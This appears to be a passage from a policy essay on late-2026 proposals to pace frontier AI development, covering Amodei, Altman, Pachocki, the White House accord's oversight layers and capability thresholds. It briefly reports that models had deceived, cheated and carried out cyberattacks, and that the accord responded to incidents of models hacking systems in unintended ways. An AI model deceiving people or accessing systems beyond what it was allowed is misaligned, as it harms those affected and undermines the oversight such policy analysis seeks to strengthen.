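Amodei expected rapid progress well before he wanted to slow it. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared governments to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He changed his mind more about how useful extra time would be. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying alignment in the models of that time was like studying human psychology in bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn from them. He now believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. McAleese had also suggested that late research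 might be worth more than early research.

He still opposes stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He had written in September that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so in his view delay would mean more deaths from disease. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so that China would not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

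In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants much more than pacing, asked Amodei to say more clearly whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. A verified agreement would remove the objection about rivals, so if Amodei still refused, the dispute would be about AI's benefits and how safely anyone can build it. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

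Sam Altman's views have changed less than his recent statements suggest. OpenAI argued for a gradual transition in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) it suggested that developers could agree on a yearly cap on how fast the most advanced AI improved. However, it was writing about future systems and considered the risks of existing ones comparable to those of other internet technologies. In September 2026 Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier". In a post on 30 November, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he went further and called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. He would relax them as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

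Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei's proposal, according to Alberto. So did Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter in March 2023 and publicly announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not stop a company from using its best model to build the next one, the danger that *Pacing the Frontier* describes.

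Mark Zuckerberg of Meta welcomed the accord that followed in September, which contained no slowdown. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He accused Amodei of thinking AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that open development is safer. His objection concerns the concentration of power and could apply at any rate of progress. OpenAI made the related argument in *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition helps prevent such concentration, but concluded that competitors need common safety standards.

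### Testing the commercial explanations

Since at least May 2023, critics have suspected that AI companies' warnings are a form of marketing. That month, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that the suspicion returned in 2026 because Anthropic had confidentially filed draft paperwork for a public share offering. A slowdown could also help leading companies keep their lead. There are commercial reasons to oppose a slowdown too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers slowed down, and a company that is behind may not want to stop while it is catching up.

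If the warnings were only advertising, the companies should avoid any restraint that costs them money, and the record on this is mixed. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. At four months per doubling, time horizons grow about 27% in six weeks, so the delay was a real but modest sacrifice. Anthropic said it wanted the time to improve alignment and to protect the model from theft, though theft would also hurt its business. Meanwhile, both companies had continued to release advanced models, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*, which cites the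 *Washington Post*.

Commercial interest may well explain the timing of these calls and the choice of remedies. A company with good safety practices gains from a rule that requires them of everyone, whether or not the rule is a good idea. But commercial interest cannot explain why Hinton and Bengio, who were not running AI companies, had given similar warnings for years. Rivals should also have objected if the leaders simply wanted to protect their position, yet Musk supported Amodei and Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' statement, though neither had to give anything up by doing so.

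### From the accord to December 2026

President Trump rejected the slowdown. According to Alberto, he said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* criticized Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. Each company promised four layers of oversight:

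1. Technical controls that monitor its models during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The accord does not limit the pace of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method, so a company can choose undemanding ones. The signatories agreed only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They also promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is plainly a response to the summer's incidents and fits the view that the companies had been careless.

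The White House also agreed in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed the agreement in his second essay. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it falls far short of his third step, international coordination on pace, because neither government would learn how fast the other's companies were progressing.

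The proposals became more specific in November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that on the 22nd Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to cross a common threshold until they can monitor their models better. He would base the threshold partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely pieces. Exame reports that the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks unknown new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5, and the new abilities may appear near 2.0.

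People can accept a threshold based on ability without agreeing on a date. Those who expect slow progress can assume it will not restrict development for years. But each company uses different data, and improvements after the initial training can make a model more capable without changing its score. Pachocki did not propose a figure for the limit.

Pachocki and Amodei also disagree about why progress sped up. Amodei says the main cause was AI's growing ability to build its successors. Pachocki attributes the acceleration at OpenAI mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. Each may be right about his own company. If Pachocki's explanation holds across the industry, a rule against AI improving itself would not address the main causes of the recent acceleration.

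In his November essay, Amodei proposes such a rule as part of a law that would also require risk assessments, testing and external evaluators inside each company. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. If a company builds a model every 90 days with help from the previous one, the wait lengthens each round to 104 days and reduces the number of rounds per year from about four to about 3.5. If AI shortened a round to two weeks, the same wait would double its length. A waiting period slows development only slightly at today's pace but much more during an intelligence explosion, so people who disagree about whether an explosion is coming could still agree on the rule.

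Even voluntary promises have been hard to keep in full. Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but Mowshowitz wrote on 2 December that neither had fully done so, partly because they wanted to protect their intellectual property. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman had explained three pacing proposals to staff, and predicts that getting all the leading developers to agree on one will be difficult.

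### Whether the researchers' agreement mattered

Governments had acted after earlier appeals from researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) lists events from the six months after its pause letter, including hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the European AI law. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just made AI a major political subject, so much of this might have happened without the letter.

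The order of events in 2026 provides a little more evidence of what shaped policy. In July the employees asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of development. In September the government got the companies to promise audits and security, and explicitly addressed unauthorised hacking, but did not address the pace. The hotline is the closest thing to the international effort the employees wanted. The incidents therefore probably influenced the White House's requests more than the employees' statement did. Researchers may have helped make outside evaluation acceptable, since Amodei had proposed it about two weeks earlier and his rivals had agreed.

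Their agreement may have mattered more inside the companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. A company is more likely to propose a limit if it knows its rivals' senior researchers want one too. Pachocki signed in July and proposed a limit in November, which Altman endorsed. But by early December the companies had not agreed on a threshold, and OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

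The Democrats' victories in the November elections make a federal law more likely, though Trump still opposes broad restrictions. Legislators who want such a law can point to the 1,171 employees who asked for the ability to slow AI development. The employees did not specify what evidence would justify a slowdown, and researchers who disagree about how fast AI will progress are most likely to disagree about that.
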